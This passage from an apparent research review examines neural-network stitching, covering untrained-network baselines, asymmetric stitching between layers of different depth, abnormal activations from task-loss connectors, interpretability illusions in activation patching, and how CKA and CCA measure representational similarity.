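One random layer changes the angles between images only moderately, but the changes add up. Poole and colleagues (2016) and Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) analysed how pairs of inputs move through many wide random layers. Let c be the cosine of the angle between two images' activations. Its value after the next layer depends only on c once the activations have settled to a steady length, and after many layers it approaches a fixed value wherever it started. For ReLU layers whose weights keep the average size of the activations constant, the rule is

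c′ = [ √(1 − c²) + c (π − arccos c) ] / π

The fixed value here is 1, at which all images point in the same direction. Applying the rule repeatedly to a pair of unrelated images and a pair of similar ones gives:

| Random layers | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c for the unrelated pair | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| c for the similar pair | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

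After ten layers, the difference between the pairs has shrunk from 0.9 to less than 0.1. With larger weights and some other non-linearities, the fixed value lies below 1, and similar images become less alike until they are no more similar than unrelated ones. In both cases, it becomes harder with depth to tell from the activations which images were originally similar. A linear classifier can still magnify small differences, but this requires large weights, which ordinary training may not reach.

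The rule describes plain, fully connected layers. A residual network adds each block's input back to its output, which should slow the drift.

### Linear probes on untrained image networks

Smith and colleagues measured the decline with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on frozen activations. They passed greyscale MNIST digits and plain colour patches through untrained ResNet-18 networks and averaged the probes' test accuracy over five runs:

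| Cut | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale digits | 97.94% | 98.33% | 98.26% | 97.01% | 93.77% | 82.88% |
| Colour patches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The number of features alone can't explain these scores, because the 3,136 features before the second residual block have a capacity of about 6,300, far below MNIST's 60,000 training images. A linear classifier on MNIST's raw pixels usually gets about 92% of test digits right, so the early random layers seem to make digits easier to separate, as the random unit did for XOR.

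The later fall in accuracy fits the drift towards a common direction, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. As depth increases, the number of features also shrinks, to 512 before the final classifier, and the network merges neighbouring positions, which blurs the strokes. Randomly projecting the early activations down to 512 numbers before training the probe would test the effect of size. If accuracy stayed near 98%, the smaller number of features couldn't be the main cause. Smith and colleagues also didn't tune the probes, so better training might recover some of the lost accuracy.

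Colour patches avoid most of these problems because each colour forms a tight cluster from the start and a flat patch has no strokes to blur. The outcome still depends on the architecture. In untrained LeNet-style networks, accuracy on colour fell from 95.33% at the first cut to 88.20% at the last, where the standard deviation between runs was nine points. This variation may be why some untrained LeNet-style senders stitched successfully and others didn't. Accuracy on digits fell from 95.12% to 86.15%.

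### Untrained sentence encoders

Language researchers had found strong untrained baselines several years earlier. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained and untrained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word. A classifier used the activations at each word to predict the word's part of speech or its supertag, a finer label for its grammatical role with 1,327 possible values. The classifier had one hidden layer, so it was somewhat stronger than a linear probe. The simplest baseline gave each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

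| Task and share of labelled sentences | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Best trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Supertag, all | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

The untrained network comes within three points of the trained one on parts of speech and within eight on supertags when the classifier is trained on all the labels, but it falls below the simple baseline with 1% of them. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to random layers passing on which words are nearby, which lets the classifier memorise which combinations go with which tags. They checked this by training classifiers to identify neighbouring words, and the untrained networks did better than all the trained ones. Varying the amount of labelled data would also be useful in stitching. If an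 untrained sender matches a trained one only when the connector is trained on plenty of labelled images, the classes are still better organised in the trained sender's representation.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, gave untrained encoders a better starting point, namely word vectors that other researchers had already trained. They tested three kinds of random encoder on ten sentence tasks, training only a linear classifier on top. Pooling the original 300-number word vectors gave an average score of 79.9. The best random encoder for each task, with 4,096 features, averaged 82.9, and a trained encoder called InferSent averaged 84.5. (Eight of the ten scores are accuracies and two are correlations, multiplied by 100.)

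Wieting and Kiela present their method as an application of Cover's insight that problems are easier to separate in high dimensions. The extra features did improve scores, but the scores were measured on test sentences, so the capacity to fit arbitrary labels can't explain them. The word vectors alone gave most of the score, and Wieting and Kiela conclude that good word vectors matter more than the encoder.

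### Untrained transformers

Results from 2025 and 2026 show the same dependence on the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares linear probes on BERT, a pretrained language model, with probes on 100 copies that have random weights. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative. Those on the pretrained model beat guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish their accuracy from that of probes on the random copies at any layer. With only 1,000 sentences and 768 features per layer, a probe could fit almost any training labels, so overfitting may have hidden some of the benefit of pretraining. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

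Another experiment in the paper separates the effect of the input from that of the layers by keeping the trained word vectors of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomising the rest. Linear probes then predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning that the probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After all the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38, so the layers added nothing and gradually lost some of the information in the word vectors. The final layers of the intact model did clearly better than the random ones.

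*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports results from probes on a network that designs molecules. On 32,054 molecules, probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. The input description of each atom already contains much of the information the probes use.

Untrained transformers do worse when the input lacks such a shortcut. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals, and trained linear probes to predict each figure's position from 768 features of DINOv3, an image transformer. The pretrained network reached an average R² of 0.88 and the untrained one 0.33. Tuning the penalty on the probe's weights raised the untrained result to 0.66, so half of its apparent deficit came from the probe's training. The gap remained widest for the animals, which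 are small. Position accounted for about 18% of the variance in the pretrained features but only 2% in the untrained ones. A probe or connector can amplify that 2%, so its accuracy doesn't indicate how little of the representation it uses.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful features directly in the dimensions of three language models. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and untrained copies scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the untrained models' small advantage over chance to similarities between the input word vectors, which pass through the random layers.

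### How much of easy stitching this explains

For colour patches, random features can explain all of it, since an untrained sender did as well as a trained one at every cut.

High dimension helps the connector relabel such clusters, because ten points are far below the capacity of 512 features, but it doesn't produce the clusters. The colour patch clusters come from the input, while the experimenters created those in the artificial noise.

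An intact trained network classifies 99% of greyscale digits correctly, 89 points above guessing. A linear probe on untrained features achieves about 99% of that advantage at the first cut and 82% at the last. At early cuts, these figures are only a rough guide to stitching, because a probe can weight every position separately, while a 1×1 connector can't but is followed by the receiver's non-linear layers. At the last cut, the hybrid is only a linear classifier of the sender's activations, so an untrained sender can't do better than the best linear probe.

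Random features explain much less of stitching's success on photographs. Untrained senders have a high penalty at deep cuts on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so when a trained sender succeeds at those cuts, training must have made the classes easier to separate.

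## Stitching between layers of very different depth

If training makes the classes easier to separate with each layer, a network's last layers should be its best senders, even for a receiver cut near its input. Bansal and colleagues and Csiszárik and colleagues couldn't have noticed this, because they stitched layers at matching depths. If stitching measures similarity, however, early and late layers of a classifier should stitch badly, because they have different functions.

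### The triangle of high scores

Hernandez and colleagues stitched all 256 ordered pairs of their 16 small residual networks at every combination of depths. For each pair, they put the hybrids' accuracies in a grid, with a row for each sender layer and a column for each receiver layer.

They expected high scores only near the diagonal. Each sender layer would match one receiver layer clearly better than most others, and different sender layers would have different best matches. Bansal and colleagues had found that corresponding layers match, and researchers commonly assume that each layer discards some detail of the image, so distant layers should hold different information.

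Instead, high scores filled the whole triangle below the diagonal. If the sender has I layers and the receiver has J, stitching sender layer i into receiver layer j gave an accuracy near 90% whenever

j / J ≤ i / I

A sender layer therefore stitches well into every receiver layer at a shallower relative depth, however large the gap. This doesn't contradict Bansal and colleagues, whose results all come from stitching layers at the same relative depth.

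Hernandez and colleagues also stitched ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 into each other on CIFAR-10 and found the same triangle in both directions. ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks and ResNet-34 has 16, so this pair shows more clearly that relative depth matters rather than layer number. Block 8 is only halfway through ResNet-34, so for that block the rule covers only the first four blocks of ResNet-18. However, the two networks also shrink their grids at roughly the same relative depths, so grid size might matter more than relative depth itself.

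### Stitching a network to its own layers

Balogh and Jelasity looked for the same effect within single networks. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) to classify CIFAR-10 images, then stitched each network to itself at every pair of blocks. Stitching a late layer into an earlier one sends the activations through the blocks in between a second time, while stitching an early layer into a later one skips those blocks.

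The table gives their ResNet-18 results for task-loss stitching, as a share of the intact network's accuracy.

| Sender block | Into 1 | Into 2 | Into 3 | Into 4 | Into 5 | Into 6 | Into 7 | Into 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 95% | 86% | 74% | 62% | 49% | 40% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 84% | 70% | 57% | 45% |
| 3 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 87% | 74% | 63% |
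| 4 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 92% | 82% | 70% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| 6 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| 7 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every score below the diagonal is at least 97%. Activations from the last block can be stitched in after the first block, pass through blocks 2 to 8 again and still give full accuracy. Stitching from the first block to the last, which skips blocks 2 to 8, leaves only 40% of the accuracy.

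Balogh and Jelasity then checked which layer each layer was most similar to. They consider it a bare minimum for any definition of similarity that a layer be most similar to itself. Task-loss stitching met this requirement for only 51 of 80 ResNet layers (64%) and 29 of 120 transformer layers (24%), while CKA, two other similarity indices and direct matching met it for every layer. Task-loss stitching fell short even though its connectors started from the direct-matching solution, which leaves the activations unchanged when a layer is stitched to itself.

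These percentages make the contrast look sharper than it is. Task-loss stitching often picks the wrong layer because several layers almost tie. Every score in the bottom row of the table rounds to 100%, and two scores that both round to 100% differ by fewer than 100 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The similarity indices pass almost by definition, since CKA between a set of activations and itself is 1, the highest possible value. The near ties are the more important finding, because with them the score hardly distinguishes the first block from the last when the last is the sender.

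Distant layers of a ViT-Ti trained on ImageNet also stitched well after only five epochs of connector training, so the effect isn't limited to CIFAR-10. Balogh and Jelasity also built a ResNet without pooling, so that every layer had the same grid size, and its distant layers could still be stitched. Differences in grid size therefore can't be the main reason for the high scores. They may still contribute to the low scores above the diagonal, because shrinking a grid loses information, as Hernandez and colleagues point out, while enlarging it by copying values doesn't.

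### A worked example with XOR

A very small network can show the same asymmetry. Its input is two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is XOR(x₁, x₂), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The early layer passes on both bits. The late layers compute s = XOR(x₁, x₂), and a final readout outputs 1 if its input is above ½.

To stitch the deep activation s into the early layer, the connector has to turn one number into two. The linear map s → (s, 0) works, because XOR(s, 0) = s:

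| Input (x₁, x₂) | Deep activation s | Connector's output | Hybrid's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The hybrid is always right, so the stitching penalty is zero. In the other direction, the connector has to turn the two bits into a single number for the readout, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To get all four cases right, f must be above ½ for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and at most ½ for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the first two values of f have the same sum as the last two, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and that sum can't be both above 1 and at most 1. The connector can therefore get at most three cases right, as it does with f = x₁ + x₂, which fails only on (1, 1).

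In the successful stitch, the late layers receive only two of their four usual inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 0), and they sometimes receive one where the intact network would have produced a different activation. For the input (0, 1), for example, the intact network's early activation is (0, 1), but the hybrid's is (1, 0).

If all four inputs are equally common, s contains one bit of information and the early layer contains two. Knowing s tells us nothing about x₁ or x₂ individually. With direct matching, the closest affine fit is therefore (½, ½) for every input, so the hybrid always gives the same answer and is right half the time. A task-loss stitch can thus work perfectly even if no affine map can recover any of the variation in the receiver's activations.

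### Why late layers stitch into early ones

Late layers may keep more of the image's detail than researchers usually suppose. This is possible in principle, since i-RevNet discards no information until its final stage and still classifies about as well as a standard network. If late layers do keep this detail, a connector could recover roughly what the receiver's early layers would have computed from the image. If affine maps can recover the detail, direct matching should also work from late layers to early ones.

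Hernandez and colleagues could not get high accuracy from connectors trained to match the receiver's activations, even after 30 epochs instead of four. They suggest that only a few directions in the activations matter for the task, and that training to match activations doesn't prioritise them. They also stitched intermediate layers into the start of the network, so that the connector's output was an image. The images were less detailed when the sender was cut at a deeper layer. Both results are evidence against the explanation that the sender retains detail, at least detail that such a simple connector can recover.

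Language models may differ from image classifiers. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compared layers of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b without training any connectors. It used information imbalance, which measures whether sentences that are close neighbours in one layer are also close in another. Late layers predicted early ones much better than the reverse. The paper's explanation is that the last layer needs concrete information about words to predict the next one. An image classifier only has to output a class, so its last layers need to keep less of this detail.

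If late layers instead keep little more than the class, as in the XOR example, the triangle is expected. This explanation, which Hernandez and colleagues also mention, predicts that a sender's score depends mainly on how well its activations separate the classes. The last column of the ResNet-18 table fits this prediction. At that cut, the hybrid is in effect a linear classifier of the sender's activations, and its scores rise steadily from 40% to 100%.

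One could test whether late layers keep usable detail about the input or only its class by stitching a network trained on CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes into one trained on its 100 narrow classes. If the broad-class network's late layers keep that detail, they should stitch well into the narrow-class network's early layers. If they keep only the broad class, the stitched network would have to pick at random among five narrow classes and would be right about 20% of the time.

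Hernandez and colleagues' hacking hypothesis is that the connector supplies unrealistic activations that still get the right answer, perhaps those of an "average" member of each class. If so, the connector's output should differ markedly from the receiver's normal activations. Hernandez and colleagues' measurements were inconclusive, but Balogh and Jelasity later found such differences in most of their stitches. In Hernandez and colleagues' networks, resizing makes some difference almost inevitable. When the last stage is stitched to the first, each value has to fill an 8 × 8 square of positions, and a photograph's early activations are rarely so uniform.

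The hacking hypothesis alone doesn't explain the direction of the triangle. A connector has to separate the classes before it can give each one a suitable activation, and an affine map can separate them much better from a late layer than from an early one. The triangle may therefore depend on both unusual activations and class information.

In the first column of the table, the score is 100% for the first two sender blocks, falls to 97% for block 5 and returns to 100% for block 8. Retained detail may therefore play a part alongside class separation, since the score should keep falling with depth if only detail mattered and keep rising if only class separation did. Early senders may succeed because they resemble the receiver's layer, and late ones because they separate the classes. But the dip is only three points, which is too small to confirm this.

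Athanasiadis and colleagues tested whether the high scores between distant layers came from training the connectors on the task loss. They trained connectors without labels to match the receiver's activations at the cut and at later layers, stopping before the final classifier. They concluded that the similarity reflects how the networks work internally and is not an artefact of training on the task. This makes it less likely that the connectors merely exploit quirks of the final decision. It doesn't show that detail survives, because the receiver's deepest activations may encode little beyond the class, and a connector could then match those activations by passing on little more than the class.

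### Similarity or a one-way ordering

Hernandez and colleagues treat a hybrid's accuracy as a similarity score and conclude that stitching may not always measure similarity accurately. Balogh and Jelasity reach a stronger version of this conclusion for task-loss stitching. The triangle does show that stitching can't be measuring similarity in the ordinary sense directly, because that similarity is symmetric and stitching gives 100% in one direction and 40% in the other.

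The triangle is less surprising if a successful stitch shows only that the sender's layer, after an affine map, serves the receiver's late layers at least as well as the receiver's own early layers do. Bansal and colleagues' phrase "at least as good" already has this one-way meaning. Many layers can be at least as good as a given layer, so on this reading the measure is not flawed for failing to single out that layer. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) points out that symmetric measures can hide which of two systems contains more information, so being one-way can even be an advantage.

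However, stitching doesn't order layers by how much information they contain. The data-processing inequality implies that a late layer can't contain more information about the image or its label than an early one. Almudévar and Ortega therefore expect stitching to be easier from early layers to late ones. An unrestricted connector can always stitch a layer's input into its output, because the connector can be the layer itself. Almudévar and Ortega expect stitching the output into the input to fail because the layer has lost information.

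The triangle runs the other way because an affine connector can't compute what the skipped layers compute, and because the information that late layers lose isn't needed for the classification. An affine map can use the class information more easily as depth increases, which is why s is the better sender in the XOR example even though it contains only half the information.

Almudévar and Ortega also measured the asymmetry across their 12,459 pairs of layers. The difference between the two directions was most often close to zero but large for many pairs. They attribute the large differences to lost information, though the limits of simple connectors could also produce them.

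Stitching in both directions and taking the lower relative accuracy gives a symmetric score. In the ResNet-18 table, this score is 40% for blocks 1 and 8, 86% for blocks 1 and 4, and 98% for blocks 1 and 2. The triangle of high scores becomes a band around the diagonal, although blocks 6, 7 and 8 remain almost interchangeable.

The two-way score can still be high for networks that use different cues. In Smith and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits, the colour network and the digit network stitched into each other at the first cut with no loss of accuracy, so taking the lower of the two directions would give them a score of 100%.

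## Stitched representations that the receiver does not meet in normal use

Treating a working hybrid as evidence that two networks encode similar information assumes that the receiver's late layers work well only on activations like those they normally receive. The successful stitches with noise clusters are evidence against this assumption, but they used artificial input. A more direct test uses ordinary photographs and compares the connector's output with the receiver's normal activations at the same layer.

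### A separate detector for each layer

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task-loss connectors reach high accuracy by producing out-of-distribution representations. To check this, they took a method for spotting unfamiliar images and applied it to activations instead of pixels. Each receiver layer had its own detector, and the test had three steps:

1. They trained the detector to classify CIFAR-10 images from the receiver's normal activations at that layer.
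2. They fine-tuned it on the activations that the receiver produces for two kinds of image, half of them resembling CIFAR-10 and half taken from a collection of 300,000 miscellaneous images. This training lowers a quantity called energy for the familiar images and raises it for the others.
3. They ran CIFAR-10 images through the sender and the connector, and compared the energies of the resulting activations with those of the receiver's own.

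The energy of an activation is

E = −log Σ_j exp(f_j)

where f_j is the detector's raw score for class j. If one of ten scores is 25 and the rest are 0, the energy is about −25. If all ten scores are 4, it is about −6.3. Fine-tuning penalises familiar images with an energy above −25 and unfamiliar ones with an energy below −7, so low energy means that the detector strongly favours at least one class.

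Balogh and Jelasity report the comparison as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 means the detector can't distinguish the two, and 1 means it separates them completely. The detectors' training data included no stitched activations, so they can't have learned to recognise a connector's output.

Each detector was a whole ResNet-18 or nearly a whole ViT-Ti. Balogh and Jelasity first tried smaller detectors with the same architecture as the receiver's remaining layers. These classified activations well at every depth but were very poor at recognising unfamiliar activations in deep layers.

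### Accurate hybrids with abnormal activations

With task-loss stitching, the hybrids were mostly still accurate, even between distant layers, but most AUROC values were close to 1, and the detector often separated the two sets completely. The clear exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to the same layer of another network. In the transformers and in the last ResNet blocks, even corresponding layers often gave abnormal activations.

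The most surprising cases are layers stitched to themselves. The connector started as the identity map, so the hybrid was initially the intact network and its activations were normal. After 30 epochs of training on the task, some of these connectors produced activations that the detector could distinguish from normal ones.

The task loss does not keep a connector at the identity. Suppose the last cut comes just before a linear classifier with two classes and no offsets. Doubling the activations doubles the class scores, so a probability of 90% for the right class becomes 98.8%. The loss on that image falls from 0.105 to 0.012, and the classifier's decisions stay the same. This example shows why training can move activations that were already good enough, though the detectors may have picked up some other change.

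Direct matching, by contrast, produced accurate hybrids only when the activations were close to normal according to the detector. Both methods used affine connectors, and the task-loss connectors started from the direct-matching solution, so the shift away from normal activations must come from training on the task.

Differences in grid size don't explain the abnormal activations either. When activations were stitched into the first block of ResNet-18, those from the first two blocks were much harder to tell from normal ones than those from the six later blocks, which all have smaller grids. But in the ResNet without pooling, connectors trained on task loss between distant layers still produced abnormal activations.

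The assumption about the late layers is therefore false as stated, at least for these networks, because those layers work well on many activations that a detector can reliably distinguish from the ones they normally receive. The detector experiments covered only image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and Balogh and Jelasity say it isn't clear how far the problem extends to other tasks and larger models.

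### Squared error, generated images and rank

Hernandez and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler test of their hacking hypothesis. For each image, they measured the mean squared error between the connector's output and the receiver's own activations. They compared task-loss connectors with connectors trained by direct matching, which served as the benchmark for low error. They expected the error to be many orders of magnitude larger for task-loss connectors if those connectors were hacking the receiver.

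The task-loss error was usually larger than the direct-matching error, but not by as much or as consistently as they had hoped, and they concluded that the question remains open. In three of their four sets of averages over all pairs of layers, the task-loss error was less than three times the direct-matching error. In the fourth, it was about 1,000 times as large. For corresponding layers alone, the ratios ranged from about 3 to about 320, so large ratios don't occur only in stitches between distant layers.

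A low ratio is also hard to interpret, because the benchmark may itself match the receiver's activations poorly. In the XOR example, the direct-matching connector outputs (½, ½) for every input, and its average squared distance from the receiver's activations is ½. The task-loss connector outputs (s, 0), which matches those activations exactly for two inputs and is at a squared distance of 2 for the other two, so its average is 1. The ratio is only 2, even though the task-loss hybrid is correct on every input and the direct-matching hybrid is correct on half of them.

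Hernandez and colleagues also hoped that their generated images would show whether the connector was exploiting the receiver, but they saw no pattern apart from the loss of detail. Inspecting the images by eye couldn't have ruled out exploitation, because changes too small for a person to notice can alter a classifier's output.

Smith and colleagues estimated the numerical rank of the output from the receiver's first layer after the stitch. This rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. They computed the singular values of the activations' covariance matrix and counted those above a thousandth of the largest. If the values were 100, 10, 1 and 0.05, the rank would be 3.

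In the experiments with coloured digits, the digit network and the matched network both stitched successfully into the digit network, but the rank differed clearly between these two senders at the cuts before the second and third residual blocks. Noise clusters also gave a different rank from trained senders. Smith and colleagues treat a difference in rank as additional evidence that the senders learned different information. They warn that equal rank wouldn't show that the receiver treats two senders alike, and that rank in general is not a meaningful measure of whether two representations carry similar information.

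Even this limited use of rank is doubtful. Stitching the digit network to itself also changed the rank from that of the intact network. Since the sender and receiver were identical, the connector must have caused the change. It could also account for some of the difference in rank between the digit and matched senders.

### Whether abnormal activations imply different representations

Balogh and Jelasity argue that abnormal activations are the main reason why task-loss stitching rates distant layers as highly similar, and they call such activations undesirable in a measure of similarity. But their own results show that abnormal activations don't imply that two representations differ, since stitching a layer to itself can also produce them. The detector tests the output of a particular connector, and another connector between the same two layers might produce normal activations.

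The opposite inference also fails, because the detector checks whether an activation would be normal for some image, not whether it is normal for the image in question. In the XOR example, the task-loss connector produces only activations that the receiver gets in normal use, though sometimes for the wrong input, so a detector that checks activations one at a time would find nothing wrong. A connector trained on shifted labels could likewise map every 7 to a normal activation for an 8. Squared error would detect both problems because it compares activations image by image.

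A detector can also respond to differences that have no effect on the receiver. Suppose the receiver's next layer uses only the sum of two activations. Replacing (3, 1) with (103, −99) leaves the sum at 4 and changes nothing downstream, but any reasonable detector would flag it. The small detectors that Balogh and Jelasity discarded were built like the receiver's late layers and couldn't recognise unfamiliar activations in deep layers. The larger detectors may therefore have relied on features that the late layers don't compute, although Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the small detectors simply lacked the capacity.

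Every imperfect connector shifts the activations a little, and small shifts add up. In a layer with 2,048 independent, normally distributed entries, moving each entry by a tenth of its standard deviation moves the whole activation by about 4.5 standard deviations along one line. An ideal detector would then reach an AUROC of 0.999, so an AUROC near 1 is weak evidence that the shift in each entry is large. But this accumulation doesn't explain the difference between the two training methods. Direct matching is imperfect too, and its output scored close to normal on the same detectors whenever the hybrid was accurate.

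The inference depends on whether the receiver's late layers process the stitched activations as they process the receiver's own. The same problem arises in research on language models.

### The same dispute over activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find which part of a network carries a particular feature of the input. They run the network on input A and save its activations, then run it on input B with some of the saved activations swapped in. If the output changes as though B had A's feature, they conclude that the swapped part carries the feature. As in stitching, they treat the right answer after a swap as evidence of what the activations represent.

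Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this conclusion can go wrong when the patch changes only one direction in the activations. Take a layer with two activations. The first is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but no later layer uses it. The second can change the output, but it is 0 on all normal inputs. Now patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which means replacing B's component along v with A's:

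patched B = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second activation rises from 0 to 1 and the output changes. The patch took the difference between A and B from an activation with no effect and used it to switch on one that is normally dormant, so it only appears to have found the feature.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in a language model with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the patch produces the desired output. A task-loss connector learns in much the same way, but it adjusts a whole matrix instead of one direction. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS on the same task to find another direction that did carry the feature, and confirmed it with experiments on how the network uses it. They didn't conclude that patching is unsuitable in general.

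Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion was too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. A rule that rejected every stitch with abnormal activations would similarly be too broad, because it would reject some layers stitched to themselves.

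In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) separate the harmless cases from the misleading ones. They show that three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, move activations away from their normal distribution. They call a shift harmless to many claims if it leaves the later layers' output unchanged, as with the two activations that sum to 4. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs.

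One example from Grant and colleagues has three hidden units whose outputs add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Normal class A inputs activate the first unit or the second, with scores of 0.25 and 0.5. The third unit stays at zero on all normal inputs. Grant and colleagues then add the average difference between the classes to the activations of a class B input. The score becomes 0.5, the same as for a genuine class A input, but all of it comes from the third unit, which can't be detected from the output alone.

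Such a shift doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right output, but it undermines the claim that the network normally gets its answer this way. Its effects may also appear only on other inputs. In an extended version of the example, the altered network gives the expected answer in one context but switches to a third class in another, where the original network wouldn't. Grant and colleagues found in experiments with synthetic data that interventions that shifted activations more tended to transfer less well to new classes. They acknowledge that they have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

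In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether the size of the shift can serve as such a method. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. On the test prompts, the pathways had no effect unless an intervention activated them. By switching the pathways off again, they could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

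Distance from normal activations was a poor guide to whether a stitching success was genuine. On the task of choosing between "he" and "she", two standard measures gave AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for picking out the successes that depended on a planted pathway. Values below 0.5 mean that these successes tended to lie closer to normal activations than the genuine ones did. Neither measure's AUROC exceeded 0.62 on either task. Balogh and Jelasity's trained detectors are more elaborate and might do better, but a larger shift at the cut is not reliable evidence that a success is less genuine.

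Liu and Chen got better results by looking at later layers. Their test restricts each unit in those layers to the range it has on normal inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. When the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal ranges, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

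They also found that optimised interventions tend to use hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained with an easily detectable pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on that pathway. On a verb agreement task, the share for GPT-2, the smallest model, was at most 7%, probably because the model's own signal was stronger. These figures describe what an optimiser does when such a pathway exists and don't measure how often such pathways exist. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range, though the test would have missed nearly all unusual combinations of normal values.

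The same test would suit stitched networks. One could record the range of every unit in the receiver's late layers for each class, restrict the hybrid's units to those ranges, and measure its accuracy again. A large drop would suggest that the hybrid depends on processing that the receiver doesn't normally do. If accuracy stayed about the same, the abnormal part of the connector's output would probably be harmless. That result still wouldn't show that the sender carries similar information, since a connector that gives every 7 the normal activation for an 8 would also pass the test.

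## Why stitching disagrees with CKA and CCA

Many doubts about stitching concern what the connector learns during training. Stitching results often disagree with similarity indices such as CKA, which use no connector and so might seem a good way to check those results.

### How the indexes work

Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers on the same n images, with one row per image and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing them with linear CKA:

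CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator sums the squared covariances between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA can also be computed by comparing images instead of neurons. XXᵀ lists how similar each pair of images is in the first layer, YYᵀ does the same for the second, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

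Rotating, reflecting or reordering the neurons leaves CKA unchanged, and so does multiplying all the activations by one number. Stretching some directions more than others does change it. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, show why the largest directions dominate. If two layers vary along the same directions, with variances aᵢ in one and bᵢ in the other, then

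CKA = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

A direction with ten times the standard deviation in both layers has 100 times the variance in each, so it adds 10,000 times as much to the numerator of CKA.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) counts every direction equally. It finds a weighted sum of the neurons in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the images. Their correlation is ρ₁. CCA then repeats the search with sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, giving ρ₂ through ρₚ, where p is the number of neurons in the smaller layer. The simplest index is the average, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change this average.

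Morcos and colleagues proposed a projection-weighted version (PWCCA) in 2018 to reduce the influence of minor, noisy directions:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum for the first layer, evaluated on every image, and xⱼ is the activation of neuron j on every image. A weighted sum gets more weight in PWCCA if the activations of individual neurons follow it closely. Because these weights add up absolute values neuron by neuron, even a rotation of the activations can change PWCCA, although multiplying them all by the same number does not.

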